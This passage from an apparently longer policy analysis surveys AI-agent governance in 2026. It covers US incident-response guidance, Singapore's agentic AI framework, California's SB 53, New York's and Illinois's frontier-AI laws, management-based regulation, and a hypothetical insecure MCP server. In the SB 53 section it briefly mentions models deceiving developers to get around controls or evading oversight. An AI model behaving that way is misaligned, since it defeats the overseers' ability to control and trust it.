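The same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions, including shutting the agent down and notifying the government. In November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, and lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses.

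Nearly ten months after the launch, the results were mostly advice, definitions and drafts. Booth and colleagues had promised a practice guide with examples built in NIST's laboratories, but it was still at the planning stage in August.

The October and November documents use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". President Trump had ordered the change, and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. NIST's centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its October definition of an agent system is almost identical to the January one, with "SI" in place of "AI". The technical definition had held up well, but a company that searches for NIST's advice on "AI agents" may now miss the newest documents.

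The centre's staff may change too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. Because the centre's advice is voluntary, its influence depends heavily on staff who can keep it useful.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents.

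Under the framework, companies should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law explains that the advice on users depends on their role. Customers dealing with an agent should know its limits and have a person to contact if something goes wrong, while employees who use agents at work need training.

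The framework mentions MCP as an example of how agents connect to tools, but most of its advice does not depend on any protocol. A company that limits the office assistant to the contracts folder follows the framework whether the assistant uses MCP or the command line.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, revised the framework on 20 May, 118 days after the launch. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the new version included industry feedback, case studies, and advice on third-party agents, multi-agent systems, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). The German retrieval guidance had not changed after more than a year. IMDA may have found revision easier because it is a single agency, whereas the German paper needed the agreement of independent federal and state authorities. IMDA had also invited companies to send in case studies, so it had new material.

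Even voluntary advice can become hard to avoid. Pillsbury (2026) points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large buyers demand, especially in finance. For example, a bank might buy software only from suppliers that follow NIST's advice on agent identity.

### Three state laws built on companies' own plans

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls it the first law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just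 over the threshold.

The heaviest duties apply to such developers if they and their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, such as how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and what would make it update the framework, but the company chooses the tests and thresholds.

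| Event | What has to happen in California | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Another year passes | Large developer reviews its framework | At least yearly |
| Large developer materially changes its framework | It publishes the new version and its reasons | 30 days |
| Developer releases a new or substantially modified model | It publishes a transparency report | By the release |
| Large developer uses its models internally | It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
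| Developer discovers a critical safety incident | It reports the incident to the state | 15 days |
| An incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer tells a suitable authority | 24 hours |

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

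This is better than waiting for the law to fail, but the department can only send its recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them. The compulsory review also leaves out the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", so nobody has a duty to report it if the most serious harms turn out to differ from those lawmakers imagined in 2025.

Those definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion would normally count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls.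 The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. In this respect the law fits agents better than the EU AI Act, which exempts most research before a product goes on sale.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If, at noon on Monday 4 January, a company discovered an incident that met both states' definitions, the New York report would be due by noon on Thursday and the California report by 19 January. A short deadline gets the warning out sooner, but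 the first report may contain little beyond the fact that an incident occurred.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum under the AI Act's rules for model providers is 3%. California's smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones.

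### Whether self-written plans work

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) gave this approach its usual name in *Management-Based Regulation*. They contrasted it with rules that require a particular technology, which work well when the regulated companies are much alike, and rules that require a particular result, which work well when the government can measure it. If neither condition holds, they argued, it may be better to make companies study their own risks and plan for them, because companies know their operations better than officials do.

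AI fits this description, with one difference. Only a few companies train frontier models, so officials could get to know each of them, but the same company may work quite differently in March and in September. A plan that the company must keep up to date can reflect those changes, at least if the company wants it to.

American food safety rules have used this method since the 1990s. A seafood or meat plant has to work out where contamination could enter, set a limit, such as a cooking temperature, at each critical point, and keep records showing it stayed within those limits. The government doesn't have to choose the equipment. Salmonella contamination fell after the meat rule came in, but the rule also set limits for salmonella, so the drop can't be attributed to the plants' safety plans alone.

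Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) provides stronger evidence. During the 1990s, 14 US states made factories write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, did not require factories to carry them out. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories and found that those subject to planning laws cut their toxic releases more than the others. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had by then made the cheap improvements.

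Other plans have been nearly worthless. BP had an approved response plan when its Deepwater Horizon well began leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and gave contact details for an expert who had died years earlier. At a hearing that June, members of Congress pointed out that other oil companies had almost identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses. The companies had met the requirement to have a plan without thinking much about a spill.

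*Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009), a study of mining, found that head offices had designed serious safety systems, but workers and local managers at some mines distrusted them and complied only superficially. An AI company's published framework may likewise be a poor guide to what its engineers do in the week before a release.

California's law at least requires large developers to follow their plans, but this gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits itself to 20 specific tests can be fined for skipping one, while a company that promises "appropriate testing" faces much less risk. Developers can also weaken their frameworks later, as long as they publish the change with a justification within 30 days.

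Publication is supposed to counter this, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare frameworks and embarrass the company with the weakest one. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own plan, but they won't improve a weak plan if the auditor checks only whether the company followed it.

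The evidence from chemicals may also overstate how well the method works. Factories had to report their toxic releases every year, so Bennear could check whether the plans had worked, but nobody can similarly count the catastrophes an AI company has avoided.

### An insecure server from a small firm

A hypothetical five-person firm sells an MCP server for searching invoices, and agents at 4,000 companies use it. The firm runs the server on its own machines without authentication. A criminal finds the address and downloads the companies' customer records.

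California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the firm, which has never trained a model. The developer of the model that called the server probably wouldn't have to report anything. If each customer lost $25,000, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the law's threshold for property damage, and the law may not count all of it as property damage. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York and Illinois laws also target large frontier developers. The EU AI Act would require the firm to cooperate with a customer that used its server in a high-risk system, but invoice searches are unlikely to be part of one.

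Voluntary guidance describes the problem much better. NIST's August post would have steered the firm towards short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and the NSA's sheet on MCP recommends scanning for unprotected servers. Singapore's framework would have led customers to limit what their agents could reach. But the firm may never have read any of this guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

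Leaving the whole job to customers would be inefficient. If each of them spent five hours checking the server, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, while the firm could probably add authentication in a week or two. Lawyers and economists call a party in the firm's position the cheapest cost avoider, and usually want the law to give it a reason to act. A short list of duties, such as checking who is calling and giving researchers a way to report flaws, would suit the firm better than a ten-topic safety framework, which would be absurd for five people.

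### What older laws can do

The firm is still subject to other laws. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws.

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and courts have long had to decide what that means as technology changes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for two barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios, and few owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

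A court could reason similarly about a server without authentication, and it could treat the advice from NIST and the NSA as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Nonbinding guidance can therefore have some legal force after an accident. The customers might still recover little, because many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, the firm's contract may limit its liability, and a five-person firm is unlikely to have $100 million.

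Consumer protection law has no revenue threshold for developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under wording that Congress adopted in 1938. It sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into the company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and in 2015 an appeals court confirmed that poor data security could count as unfair. If the invoice firm had advertised its server as secure, the FTC would also have a straightforward deception case. But the agency can pursue only a small fraction of insecure products, so it will never act against most small toolmakers.

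Data breach laws apply more automatically. Every US state has one, and a firm that holds personal data for others usually has to tell them about a breach so that they can notify the people affected. In Europe, the GDPR gives a company responsible for personal data 72 hours to notify the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These rules work the same way whether the data leaked from a filing system, a vector database or an MCP server. But American laws typically cover only listed kinds of personal information, so a stolen haulage contract might not trigger them. The duty also arises only after a breach, so a firm that learns its server is open to anyone, but finds no sign that someone got in, may not have to tell its customers.

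The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, would require action earlier. It requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, including small firms, to meet security standards and handle vulnerabilities after the sale. Its main duties are scheduled to start in December 2027. The act would cover an MCP server that customers download and run themselves, but generally not a stand-alone service like the invoice firm's, which runs on the firm's own machines. It also largely exempts volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose, and these volunteers write many of the servers that agents use.
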